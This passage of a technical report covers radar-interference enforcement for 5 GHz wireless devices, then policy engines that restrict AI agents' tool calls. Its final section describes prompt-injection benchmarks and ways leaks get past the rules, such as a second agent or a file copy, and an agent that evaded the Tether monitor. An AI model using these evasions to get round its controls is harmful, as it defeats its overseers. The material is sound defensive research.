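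A signature shows who issued the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firmware can detect a radar. The updates that broke detection came from the manufacturers, so they would have carried valid signatures.

### Three years without new certificates

The FCC suspended new DFS certifications for nearly three years while engineers investigated the interference. This was severe because the work in San Juan indicated that only a minority of DFS devices caused interference, yet the suspension also kept competent manufacturers from selling new models. It also did not repair the devices already on rooftops. But it gave the whole industry a reason to care about its weakest products, and Sanders and colleagues say that manufacturers and operators improved their self-policing largely to avoid another suspension.

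The FCC, NTIA and industry representatives spent months on a replacement for the weather-radar test signal. In the version Carroll and colleagues describe, 15 of the 30 trials use pulse spacings drawn at random from the radars' actual list. The other 15 use random spacings between 518 and 3,066 microseconds, to allow for future changes to the radars. Because the spacings vary, a device can no longer pass by recognizing one fixed pattern. The number of pulses also varies, so each burst lasts about a twentieth of a second, roughly twice as long as before.

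Other changes dealt with frequencies next to the radar's own. The original rules required a device to detect radar across only 80 percent of the bandwidth it used, and the FCC increased that share. It also changed how laboratories measure leakage outside the channel, in effect making the limit on leakage about 10 decibels stricter.

Leakage mattered because a device could obey the original rules and still interfere. When it detected a radar, it only had to move to another channel that seemed free, which could be the next one. Carroll and colleagues calculate that a device tuned 30 megahertz away from a weather radar would detect it only within about 3.3 kilometres. At that frequency separation, some devices on high sites had to be 5 to 10 kilometres away to avoid interfering. A device too far away to detect the radar but too close to avoid interfering could correctly find its new channel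 free and still disturb the radar on a nearby frequency.

NTIA could not have measured this leakage in advance, because manufacturers would not build the devices until the FCC had settled the rules. Sanders and colleagues suggest in hindsight that the first commercial devices should have gone to a few sites near radars. Engineers could then have corrected the tests before general sale. Such a trial would probably have revealed the mismatch in pulse spacing, since the mismatch appeared within minutes on the roof in San Juan, but it would not have revealed faults that later updates introduced.

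### The radars that the new tests still missed

The revised tests did not cover the radars that track rockets at launch sites such as Cape Canaveral. A radar normally waits for the echo of one pulse before it sends the next, and an echo takes about 12.4 microseconds for each nautical mile of range. To follow a rocket out to 500 nautical miles, the radar must therefore leave at least

$$500 \times 12.4\ \mu\text{s} = 6{,}200\ \mu\text{s}$$

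between pulses, which works out at about 160 pulses a second. The DFS tests went down only to about 300 a second.

The tracking radars can also send 320, 640 or 1,280 pulses a second, all within the tested range. Sanders and colleagues suspect that somebody saw these higher figures in a database and assumed that the tests covered the radars. But the launch sites rarely use the faster settings, so a device could pass every test and never react to a radar running at its usual, slower setting.

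Range staff and the FCC documented hundreds of interference cases around Cape Canaveral alone, although some involved a neighbouring band where DFS is not required. The interference can pull a tracking antenna away from the rocket. If another tracking system failed at the same time, safety officers might have to destroy a rocket that was flying normally. The tests still had this gap when NTIA published its review in December 2019, ten years after the FAA's first reports. The review recommended extending the tests down to 160 pulses a second.

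### Why the checking never ends

Sanders and colleagues conclude that this kind of sharing requires the government to keep funding test facilities and trained engineers for as long as the devices remain on sale and in use. Manufacturers informally estimated that half of their DFS devices would still be in service about ten years after purchase. During that time the firmware changes, and the radars may change too.

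An audit is harder to manipulate when the auditor buys the device anonymously. The FCC typically asked the manufacturer for a sample, so the manufacturer could pick a good unit or load suitable firmware before sending it. NTIA instead bought devices from ordinary shops without contacting the manufacturer. Its engineers also searched the control menus for ways to disable DFS, which the FCC's laboratory generally did not do.

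However, NTIA had the time and money for only a handful of these tests a year, and could not afford some professional models that cost more than $3,000. It also has an interest in recommending more audits, because it represents the federal radar users and would receive part of any extra money. Its evidence is still persuasive, because the spot checks found faults that certification could not detect.

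The FCC's recent work on test laboratories has focused on who owns them. In May 2025 it voted to stop recognizing laboratories and certification bodies owned or controlled by companies it considers a national security risk, or by foreign adversaries such as China. In September 2025 it began proceedings against seven laboratories with ties to the Chinese government. The FCC had estimated that laboratories in China test about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the US, so the policy could affect a large part of the testing system.

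A laboratory with independent owners is less likely to falsify results or overlook a deliberate weakness. But the DFS record contains no case of a dishonest laboratory. Maker A's devices detected the official signal, so an honest tester would have passed them.

### Approving the companies that run the databases

A SAS or AFC system is a service that its operator can change at any time, and an error in it can affect every device it controls. The FCC therefore approves the operator and its system together, in stages. It first reviews the operator's proposal and gives conditional approval. The system must then pass laboratory tests and a trial before it can operate fully.

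NTIA's laboratory in Boulder, which had built the DFS test equipment, also tested the SAS software for CBRS. The first SAS operators then ran limited commercial deployments and reported the results to the FCC, which gave four of them final approval in January 2020. NTIA's engineers wished that DFS had been introduced gradually in a similar way.

The FCC conditionally approved 13 AFC applicants in November 2022. Each system that went forward had to pass laboratory tests and then a public trial, in which owners of microwave links and others could enter locations and check which channels the system offered. The FCC approved the first seven systems in February 2024.

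The public trial of Nominet's white space database showed the limits of such trials, because the company later released different software, much as Maker C's firmware had changed after certification. A database is easier to fix than individual devices, because one correction reaches every device that relies on it. It is also easier to audit, because an inspector can send it test locations at any time without buying equipment or visiting rooftop installations.

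### Certifying the rules and the engine separately

SRI had hoped to simplify approval by having regulators certify CoRaL's policy engine and each policy once, separately from any radio. Under the plan Wilkins and colleagues describe, regulators would then test only whether each type of radio acted correctly on the engine's replies.

DFS never used such an engine, so its history can only suggest how the plan would have worked. One problem that fits SRI's argument well is that engineers learned moving to the next channel was not always enough. With such an engine, the FCC could have issued a revised policy with a larger minimum move, and radios could have loaded it without a redesign or a new certificate for the engine.

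Most of the other failures were in the part of the radio that SRI's plan leaves outside the engine. Maker A's model 2 would have reported that it detected no radar, and the engine would have approved the transmission, because even a perfectly verified engine cannot check such reports. Maker C's faulty firmware would have had the same result. A new policy also could not have protected the rocket-tracking radars unless the devices could already recognize the radars' slower pulses.

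The radar detector would also be hard to certify as a separate part. It shares a receiver with the network's traffic, and model 2's results show that an ordinary network setting could cut detection from 100 percent to zero. Regulators would still have to test the complete radio under realistic loads, which was the expensive part of DFS certification. The savings would be greater for rules about frequency, power or time of day, where the engine needs few facts that are hard to measure.

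*SpectraCert*, published by West, Maas and colleagues in December 2025, revives the idea in a stronger form. It proposes that radios carry a "trusted module" that blocks any transmission without a valid digital certificate. Each certificate states the permitted frequencies, places, times and power. A licence holder can pass on some of its rights by issuing further certificates, but never more than it holds. For example, a company with rights to 2.0–2.1 GHz could not authorize a radio to use 2.0–2.2 GHz. The module checks every certificate in the chain back to an authority it trusts, normally the regulator.

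West and colleagues argue that if regulators certified the module, many radios containing it might need no further certification. The module controls the radio's settings, whereas SRI's engine answers requests and relies on the radio to follow its answers. The module should therefore be better at keeping a radio within its permitted frequencies after a firmware update, as long as the update can't alter the module. It could come in several grades, from ordinary software to tamper-resistant hardware, and an authority could require a minimum grade for sensitive bands.

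The team built a working prototype at the University of Utah, but it is a low-grade version that edits the radio's configuration files and restarts or stops the radio. It shows that permissions can change automatically across several organisations, but provides little evidence that regulators could safely skip testing the radios themselves. The proposal would also leave limits on an antenna's height or tilt to certified installers, as CBRS does, because firmware cannot easily enforce them.

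The module could be a second radio that monitors the first and shuts it off if it transmits outside its permission. This monitor would check the actual signal, so it could catch a fault in the transmitter's software that a check of the settings would miss. For DFS, though, the monitor would need its own radar detector, which regulators would have to test against the same range of pulses.

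## Tampering after certification, and how it is caught and punished

A 5 GHz device that passed every radar test for certification can still interfere with radar if its operator switches off radar detection. In the early years of DFS, switching it off took no technical skill. Manufacturers sold the same product in many countries and let the installer choose the country from a menu. The American setting turned detection on, but most other countries had no DFS rule, so their settings left it off. According to Sanders and colleagues, word spread quickly among wireless internet providers that they could "improve" their equipment by choosing another country.

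### What operators and manufacturers gained

Tampering improved providers' service because the device skipped the 60 seconds of silent listening before it used a channel and never interrupted customers to move out of a radar's way. The resulting radar interference affected airports and launch sites.

Other providers replaced the supplied antenna with a dish that concentrated the signal in a narrower beam, which let them reach distant customers in canyons and on mountaintops. FCC rules allow only the antennas that the laboratory tested with the device. Manufacturers later fitted special connectors to make the swap harder, but anyone can buy matching parts.

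Third parties also supplied altered firmware designed to take certified devices outside their approved limits. It appeals to owners for similar reasons, such as more power or fewer interruptions. Sanders and colleagues mention it only in a footnote, without numbers, so the evidence about the country menu is much better.

Some manufacturers exceeded the limits themselves. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Proposes Stiff Penalty for Modification of a Previously Authorized Product*, the Taiwanese computer company ASUSTeK changed a Wi-Fi router and a Wi-Fi adapter after approval so that both could exceed their authorized power. More power gives a router a longer range, which makes it easier to sell. The FCC argued that a manufacturer that avoids the approval process may also have lower costs than competitors that follow the law. Inside Towers' *FCC Thinks its Fines for Marketing Non-Compliant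 RF Products Are Too Low* adds that ASUSTeK apparently kept selling the router for more than a year after learning of the problem.

TP-Link, another router manufacturer, admitted shipping routers to the US that let customers exceed the legal power limit by changing the country setting, according to Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation*.

### How engineers trace a device

On a weather radar's display, interference appears as a line pointing towards its source. The line doesn't show how far away the source is, and it can mislead because one very strong transmitter may produce several lines. In San Juan, engineers also studied the timing of the unwanted signals and found that they came from several sources using two different kinds of wireless equipment.

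The San Juan investigation took two weeks. The team finished its work at the radar by the second day and spent the rest of the time finding and examining devices around the city. The radar was out of service during the tests, which gave the engineers another reason to hurry.

Most Wi-Fi equipment broadcasts a network name, and FCC staff built a kit to read these names in the field. The Air Force developed an automatic version for Cape Canaveral. Some equipment uses a private protocol and has no network name, so investigators must follow its signal with a directional antenna and then go door to door. Sanders and colleagues point out that the rules do not require a device to broadcast anything that identifies it.

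Once investigators suspect a device, they can use an on-off test to confirm that it is the source. The operator switches the device off and on again while someone watches the radar display. If the line disappears and returns each time, the device is almost certainly responsible. The test requires the operator's cooperation, and it is harder to interpret if another device in the same direction is also interfering.

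Finding a device does not always end the interference. At Cape Canaveral, some devices returned to their factory channel after a power cut without their operators' knowledge, and engineers had to track them down again. When one operator left a channel, another often moved in. Foreign-registered cruise ships, whose equipment may not be set to US rules, sometimes stopped directly offshore for lifeboat drills while their wireless links pointed at the radars. The Air Force had more success in its own base housing, where a dedicated effort removed nearly all the interference.

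### The enforcement record

Sanders and colleagues list 53 FCC actions related to DFS between January 2007 and September 2019, or about four a year. The table groups them by type.

| FCC action | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of unauthorized operation | 17 | Warns the operator |
| Notice of apparent liability | 17 | Proposes a fine |
| Forfeiture order | 9 | Imposes a fine |
| Consent decree | 7 | Settles the case |
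| Ruling on a request to reconsider | 2 | Answers a challenge to an earlier decision |
| General letter | 1 | Tells operators to stop interfering |

There were fewer cases than actions, because a single case can lead to a warning, a proposed fine and a final order. The list names 36 companies or individuals, 14 of them in Puerto Rico. For 15 of the 36, the list shows only a warning. Four of the settlements were with equipment manufacturers: Motorola, Airspan, Axxcelera and Radwin.

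Two later fines were typical. WinPR and Boom Solutions, both internet providers in Puerto Rico, had each operated two devices with radar detection disabled and interfered with the San Juan weather radar. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2019) fined WinPR $25,000, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) fined Boom Solutions the same amount.

The Boom Solutions case took almost 16 months. FCC staff observed the devices on 6 November 2018, proposed the fine in August 2019 and imposed it in February 2020. The company wrote that it had fixed the problem and asked for a smaller fine because of its finances, but it sent no financial evidence by the deadline. The FCC does not reduce fines for repairs that follow an enforcement action. If it did, operators could break the rule until someone caught them and then comply to get a smaller fine.

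Larger cases could take longer. In August 2013 the FCC proposed a $202,000 fine against Towerstream, a Rhode Island provider, and the two sides did not settle until July 2016. Fines also failed to stop some operators. The FCC fined Ayustar, a San Juan operator, in January 2010, proposed another fine in July 2011 and reached a settlement in November 2013. Sanders and colleagues conclude that some operators will disable the sharing features if they can, even knowing that regulators will eventually catch and fine them.

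Manufacturers have faced larger sums. The FCC's *ASUSTeK Computer Inc* (2014) closed investigations into a tablet, routers and other wireless products, and the company paid $240,000, according to the FCC's *Equipment Marketing* page. TP-Link paid $200,000 in 2016. In June 2024 the FCC proposed fining ASUSTeK $367,436 for a second, very similar violation. WBK's *Enforcement Update* (2024) explains that this was the legal maximum under the FCC's practice of counting each model as one violation. The FCC warned that in future cases it might change this practice to reflect the number of units sold.

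The size of a fine doesn't always match the danger. In April 2024 the FCC proposed $850,000 in fines against six unlicensed broadcasters in the Boston area. WBK attributes these fines to a special law on pirate radio. They average about $142,000 each, more than five times what the San Juan providers had to pay for interfering with a radar that protects aircraft.

### What changed in 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in a case about its fines against mobile phone companies that had mishandled customers' location data (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026). But the FCC won because the Court held that its fines are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, with a jury if the company wants one. The FCC's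 factual findings carry no weight at that trial. Meanwhile, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the company in other proceedings.

The Justice Department has five years to sue and may decide not to. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) therefore calls the department's decision "the practical gateway to enforcement" in disputed cases. The law firm also notes that the FCC itself generally has only a year to act. In the Boom Solutions case, the FCC acted almost eleven weeks before that deadline.

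The ruling probably matters most for small fines, because a jury trial could easily cost the government more than $25,000. Some companies will still pay the fine to avoid legal fees or damage to their reputation, so the effect on tampering is uncertain.

Maximum fines also stayed at their 2025 level because a government shutdown prevented collection of the inflation data needed to adjust them, according to *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels* (Coats, 2026).

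Much of the FCC's recent action on equipment concerns national security, not interference. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) added routers to its list of restricted equipment based on where they are produced, which can prevent new models from being certified. In September the FCC (2026) announced conditional approvals for several series of ASUS routers after a security review by the Defense Department. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reported proposed fines against eight companies for not answering letters about restricted devices. The proposed fines averaged about $25,000, the same as the San Juan fines.

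### When breaking the rule pays

A simple model of deterrence compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected fine. If $G$ is the gain, $p$ the chance of being caught and $F$ the fine, breaking the rule pays when

$$G > pF$$

The table applies this to a fine of $25,000. The last column shows the fine needed to cancel a gain of $10,000.

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of a $25,000 fine | Fine needed to cancel a $10,000 gain |
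|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| 5% | $1,250 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $6,250 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $12,500 | $20,000 |

Suppose a provider keeps ten customers by turning off radar detection, and each is worth $60 a month after costs. The provider gains $7,200 a year, so the expected loss from a $25,000 fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of being caught within the year is above 29 percent.

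Nobody knows the real chance that an altered device will be detected, because nobody knows how many there are. The chance is probably much higher near a radar, where interference appears on a display, than in a remote valley. The devices most likely to cause harm are therefore the easiest to notice, so the system works better than you would expect from the average detection rate.

However, many offenders get a warning first, and some may never pay their fine. If the government collects only half of its fines, the expected cost at a 10 percent detection rate falls from $2,500 to $1,250. The model also leaves out legal fees and the customers a provider may lose when it has to shut down a link. For a small provider, those costs could exceed the fine.

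A fine is a weaker deterrent when the offender is a manufacturer. If a company sold 100,000 units of a model, a fine of $367,436 would be $3.67 per unit. An extra profit of $5 on each router would more than cover it, even if the company were certain to be caught. A fine for each unit sold would remove this advantage of scale.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

Writers on spectrum distinguish enforcement before a violation (ex ante), such as certification and locked settings, from enforcement after one (ex post), such as tracing and fines. Weiss, Lehr and colleagues examined how the two interact in *Enforcement in Dynamic Spectrum Access Systems* (2012), and Park, Reed and colleagues reviewed techniques for both in *Security and Enforcement in Spectrum Sharing* (2014).

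Prevention burdens every user, including those who would have obeyed anyway. Punishment mainly affects offenders, but someone has to identify them, and punishment comes too late if a radar has already missed a dangerous wind shift.

Some preventive rules apply to the hardware. For example, low-power 6 GHz devices may operate only indoors. To support this limit, they must not be weather resistant, run on batteries or have external antennas (Naik, Park and colleagues, 2020, *Next Generation Wi-Fi and 5G NR-U in the 6 GHz Bands*). An owner could still put one on a roof, but it would need shelter and mains power.

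*Spectrum Enforcement and Liability Assignment in Cognitive Radio Systems* (Atia, Sahai and Saligrama, 2008) proposes making the source of interference easier to identify by giving each radio its own pattern of short periods in which it must stay silent. If interference occurs while a radio should be silent, that radio is not the source, so repeated interference gradually narrows down which radio is responsible.

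If each radio must be silent in a randomly chosen tenth of the periods, the chance that an innocent radio's pattern fits $k$ periods of interference is $0.9^k$. After 131 periods this is about one in a million, so a false match is unlikely even among 1,000 radios. If the radios had to be silent half the time, 20 periods would be enough, but each radio would lose half its transmission time. The method assumes that the interference comes from a single radio that still obeys its silent periods, but someone who altered the radio might have disabled them.

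Woyach, Sahai and colleagues studied temporary bans as a punishment in *Crime and Punishment for Cognitive Radios* (2008). A simplified calculation shows how long a ban has to be. Let honest use of a radio be worth $b$ a day, let cheating add $g$ a day, let $p$ be the daily chance of being caught, and let each ban last $T$ days. A cheater transmits for an average of $1/p$ days, then earns nothing for $T$ days. The average daily value is

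$$\frac{b+g}{1+pT}$$

Tampering is no better than honest use if $g \le pTb$, where $g$ is the extra daily value from cheating, $p$ is the daily chance of being caught, $T$ is the length of the ban in days, and $b$ is the daily value of honest use. For example, if cheating makes a radio 50 percent more valuable and the daily chance of being caught is 5 percent, a 10-day ban removes the expected gain. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the ban must last 50 days.

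Unlike a fixed fine, a ban is a heavier penalty for those who benefit more from the radio. It could also take effect without a lawsuit. But long bans hurt people whom the system accuses by mistake. A compliant radio that is wrongly banned for 50 days after every 1,000 days of use, on average, loses nearly 5 percent of its time on the air. The ban must also be enforced by something the owner cannot alter. Otherwise, the owner can disable the enforcement, as some providers disabled radar detection.

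### Refusing to connect to banned devices

Ruehrup (2021), in *A public key infrastructure for compliant spectrum use by wireless devices*, proposes that other people's devices enforce the ban. European inspections in 2018 had found a growing number of 5 GHz devices that broke the rules. The scheme works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a digital certificate in each device, along with a secret key that lets the device prove the certificate is its own.
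2. An independent organisation or government agency publishes a list of trusted certificates and a list of revoked ones. Devices receive both lists in regular updates.
3. When two devices connect, each checks the other's certificate.
4. If inspectors find that a model breaks the radio rules, the agency revokes its certificate. Compliant devices then refuse to connect to that model.

The refusal comes from the other device, so an offender cannot avoid it by altering only their own equipment. A router that no phone or laptop will connect to is of little use, so manufacturers have a strong reason to comply.

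The proposal has several difficulties. Every manufacturer would have to add the checks, including those whose products already comply. Older devices have no certificate, so refusing them would break existing networks, while accepting them would leave an easy way around the system. A manufacturer might also register a banned model again under a new number. Revoking a certificate does not switch a device off, so the device may keep transmitting and causing interference.

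The scheme also works better against faulty models than against individual altered devices. Ruehrup considers a public list of millions of individual certificates unrealistic and prefers to revoke whole models. If the agency had done that in San Juan, it would have cut off honest owners of the same equipment. The manufacturer could revoke one device's certificate, but investigators would first have to find the device. Many of the San Juan links also connected two devices owned by the same provider, who could have removed the check from both. Ruehrup describes the system as a tool for isolating offenders once authorities have identified them, and the paper does not test it.

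### The dispute over locked firmware

Preventing owners from changing a device's software would make tampering harder, but many owners have good reasons to change it. Third-party firmware can fix security holes after a manufacturer stops issuing updates and add features the manufacturer left out. Researchers use routers with open software to test new networking methods. In 2015, FCC guidance asked manufacturers how they would keep third-party firmware off their devices. Users and engineers protested, and the FCC revised the guidance to clarify that its concern was the radio's operating limits.

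Supporters of locks reply that a router's owner has no right to interfere with a weather radar, and that fines come too late to prevent an accident. They can also cite the country menu, which showed that many operators would disable a safety feature if doing so was easy and profitable.

These positions are compatible if the lock covers only frequency, power and radar detection. The TP-Link settlement took this approach. The company had to keep its routers within the power limits but also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers so that customers could install other firmware, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. However, the same software may control both the radio and the rest of the router, so a manufacturer may find it cheaper to lock everything.

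The DFS record only weakly supports such a broad lock. The best-documented tampering involved commercial providers who used the manufacturer's own menu or changed the antenna, and a ban on independent firmware would have stopped neither. A full lock can even prolong interference. If an official update accidentally breaks radar detection, as some have, an owner who cannot reinstall the earlier version has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

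## Languages for rules on what AI agents may do

A language model only produces text, and other software carries out its tool calls, so a policy engine can check each call before it has any effect. Suppose a company's agent can read files and send e-mail, and the company wants to enforce the rule "no message to an outsider after reading confidential data". Several formal languages now exist for writing rules about tool calls. They differ mainly in how much of the agent's history a rule can refer to, and the simplest cannot express this rule.

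### What the engine receives and decides

A request to the engine usually contains the tool's name, its arguments, and the identity of the agent or of the person it works for. For an e-mail, the arguments include the recipient and the body. Some engines also receive a record of the agent's earlier steps. The engine then allows or denies the call, and some engines can require a person's approval instead.

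One rule may permit a call that another denies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a research system in which one denial outweighs any number of permissions. If no rule applies, the engine uses a default decision, and a default of "deny" makes it fail closed. FORGE also sends the agent the reason for a denial, so the agent can correct the problem and try again.

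The engine does not receive the model's reasoning, so the same rule stops a call whether the agent made a mistake or followed an outsider's hidden instructions. But a formal rule generally cannot determine what a passage of text means, so a limit on recipients is much easier to enforce than a ban on misleading messages. The engine also cannot control actions that bypass it. FORGE checks only calls that go through the software it has modified, so a program that opened its own network connection would escape the check.

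Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for these rules, which they call "policies on paths". An agent's path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Each rule $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P, s, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P$ is its path, $s$ is the step it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is information shared across all of an organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the rule. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A rule about what happened earlier also needs $P$, and a rule about what several agents did together needs $\Sigma$.

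Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into one score,

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

and an organisation would keep the expected total of these scores within a budget. The score equals the chance of at least one violation only if violations of different rules are independent. If two rules each return 0.5 for an e-mail because of the same attachment, the formula gives 0.75, although the true chance may be only 0.5. One of their sample rules also returns the sensitivity of the data on a fixed scale, which is a ranking and not a probability. The proposal has no experiments behind it. Its list of inputs is still a good way to compare languages, since no language can express a rule about information that its engine never receives.

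### Rules on a single call

Cedar is an open-source access-control language from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, which also uses it to check the tool calls of agents on its platform. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a particular user or agent on a particular resource, and it can include conditions. In plain form, the closest simple version of the example rule is:

`forbid sending e-mail if the recipient is outside the company`

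This prevents the leak, but it also blocks every other e-mail to a customer or supplier. The company could instead forbid the agent to read confidential files, but then the agent could not do any work that needs them. If the company permits both actions, the agent can read a confidential file and then e-mail its contents, because the engine decides each call separately.

Like CoRaL's engine, Cedar is stateless. InfoQ (2026) explains that audits and automated analysis rely on this property.

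Progent, a research system, restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent also uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver determines whether a change to the rules widens or narrows the agent's permissions. This check could warn an administrator who had accidentally allowed e-mail to outsiders, but it does not help with a rule that depends on an earlier call.

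As with CoRaL, other software can keep the history. It can set a flag when the agent reads a confidential file and include the flag in every later request, so a single-call rule can test it. But the code that sets the flag is then outside the rule language, so the tools that analyse the rules cannot find mistakes in it.

### Rules on order and timing

In August 2026, AWS announced Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. One of the rules InfoQ cites as needing such conditions is almost identical to the example rule.

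AgentSpec, an earlier language, is harder to classify because papers disagree on how far its rules can take past actions into account. Palumbo and colleagues group it with systems that can restrict sequences of actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) treats it as mainly a language for single calls, with some rules that take history into account, but adds that a determined programmer could probably make it do more than its published tests show. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) calls it stateless.

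Metric first-order temporal logic is a more general option. It adds operators for time to first-order logic, and "metric" means that a rule can state durations. The example rule becomes

$$\Box\,\forall r:\;\big(\text{send}(r)\wedge \text{external}(r)\big)\rightarrow \neg\,\blacklozenge\,\text{readConfidential}$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "always" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier time". The formula means that the agent must never send a message to an external recipient $r$ after reading confidential data. The program MonPoly can check formulas like this against a record of events. In one demonstration, Kekatos and colleagues allowed an agent to export data only if consent had been given less than 24 hours earlier. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after consent.

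The formula matches the English wording of the example rule exactly, but it may not be what the company wants. If the agent reads a salary file in the morning, it cannot confirm a lunch order with a caterer in the afternoon, even though that message contains nothing confidential. If the rule covered only the past 24 hours, the agent could write to the caterer the next day, but it could also send out the salaries.

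The rule can also miss a leak that involves two agents. Suppose one agent reads the salary file and passes a summary to another, which e-mails it to an outsider. The second agent's record doesn't list a confidential file, so the rule allows the e-mail. The company could merge the two records, but then neither agent could send external messages once either had read a confidential file.

### Rules on where data came from

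FORGE addresses this by recording which events each action depends on. Its rules are in Datalog, a language from database research that derives new facts from existing ones. The example rule takes three lines:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The first line marks an event as secret if it brings in confidential data. The second line marks any event that depends on a secret event, and because the rule refers to itself, it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. The last line denies any external message marked secret. Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single answer.

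FORGE stores messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph and links each one to the events it used. The links can run from one agent to another, so when the second agent tries to e-mail the salary summary, FORGE can trace the message to the file and deny the request.

However, FORGE draws these links conservatively, treating everything a model writes as dependent on every message in its input. Once the salary file is in an agent's conversation, the lunch order also counts as secret. Within one conversation, the Datalog rule therefore gives much the same results as the temporal formula. The Datalog rule is more precise when a company divides work between agents, because an agent that never received salary data can still write to the caterer.

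### Following data through files and programs

Coding agents are a harder case because they run commands, and a command's text may not show what it will do. One command may start a program that reads dozens of files and contacts a website. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. It then converts these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

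Tether keeps a confidentiality label for every file and another for the agent's working memory. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let $T$ be the memory's label and $\sigma(f)$ the label of file $f$. Leaving out some details about folders, the main updates are:

- Reading $f$ raises $T$ to $\max(T, \sigma(f))$.
- Copying $f$ to $g$ gives $g$ the label $\sigma(f)$.
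- Writing to $g$ from memory raises $\sigma(g)$ to $\max(\sigma(g), T)$.

The example rule then reads:

`allow an upload of f to an outside site only if T and the label of f are both Public`

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first. A rule that checked for an earlier "read" call could miss the leak, because the agent copied the inventory without reading it. Copying also leaves $T$ unchanged, so the agent can still upload other public files.

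Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved seven properties of the rules, including that an agent that starts without Secret data never gets any into its working memory. The proofs cover every allowed sequence of abstract actions, however long, but not the conversion of operating-system records into abstract actions. The team therefore tested the conversion with random programs and with an agent that tried to get around Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps.

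The table shows the example rule at each level.

| Level | The rule in plain form | What it can miss | What it blocks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call: Cedar, Progent | No e-mail to outsiders | Leaks by other routes | Every harmless e-mail to an outsider |
| Order and timing: Dogwood, temporal logic | No e-mail to outsiders once this agent has read confidential data | Leaks through a second agent | Harmless e-mail after a confidential read |
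| Source of data: FORGE | No e-mail to outsiders that depends on confidential data | Leaks through channels outside the graph | Harmless e-mail from the same conversation |
| Labels on files: Tether | No upload from a file or memory with a confidential label | Leaks of data that nobody labelled | Uploads after a broad search has opened a confidential file |

### How the engines performed in tests

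The most informative FORGE experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the e-mails, web pages and other material an agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o and went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times. In every setup below, the software repeated the user's original request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
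|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Filter that limits the available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with rules on the source of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with stricter information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE nearly eliminated the attacks, but even with the more permissive rules the agent completed a quarter fewer tasks. The last two rows use the same engine and language, so the large difference in completed tasks comes from the rules. The stricter set forbids any consequential action once untrusted material is in the conversation. The more permissive set allows or blocks an action depending on whether the user requested it and where its target came from.

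In customer-service tests, by contrast, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for an airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for a shop. The task included following the company's policy, so denying an action and explaining why could help an agent complete the task. Not every model benefited, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell slightly. FORGE's median decision time in these tests was under a millisecond. In a system of five agents that research drug safety, 15 runs without FORGE produced 40 unauthorised database queries. FORGE eliminated all of them, and the answers were correct either way.

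ActGov reduces each tool call to a short list of facts, each with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether the call sends data out and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary software fills in some of these facts, and a language model fills in those that require reading text. Because the number of combinations is finite, a solver can search them all for a case that the rules allow but a stated safety condition forbids. For the example rule, the condition could be that no call sends confidential data to an outsider. The solver can prove that the rules meet this condition, but a call could still send confidential data to an outsider if the language model fails to recognise the data as confidential.

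Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the rules over ten rounds, with human review, using half of the attack cases in each of two benchmarks. On the other half of AgentDojo's cases, no attack succeeded against any of four models. At most 0.7 percent succeeded on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from third parties. ActGov reduced the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed from 87.8 to 75.5 percent on AgentDojo and from 76.7 to 60.0 percent on AgentDyn. With Progent, the share was 81.6 percent on AgentDojo but only 21.7 percent on AgentDyn.

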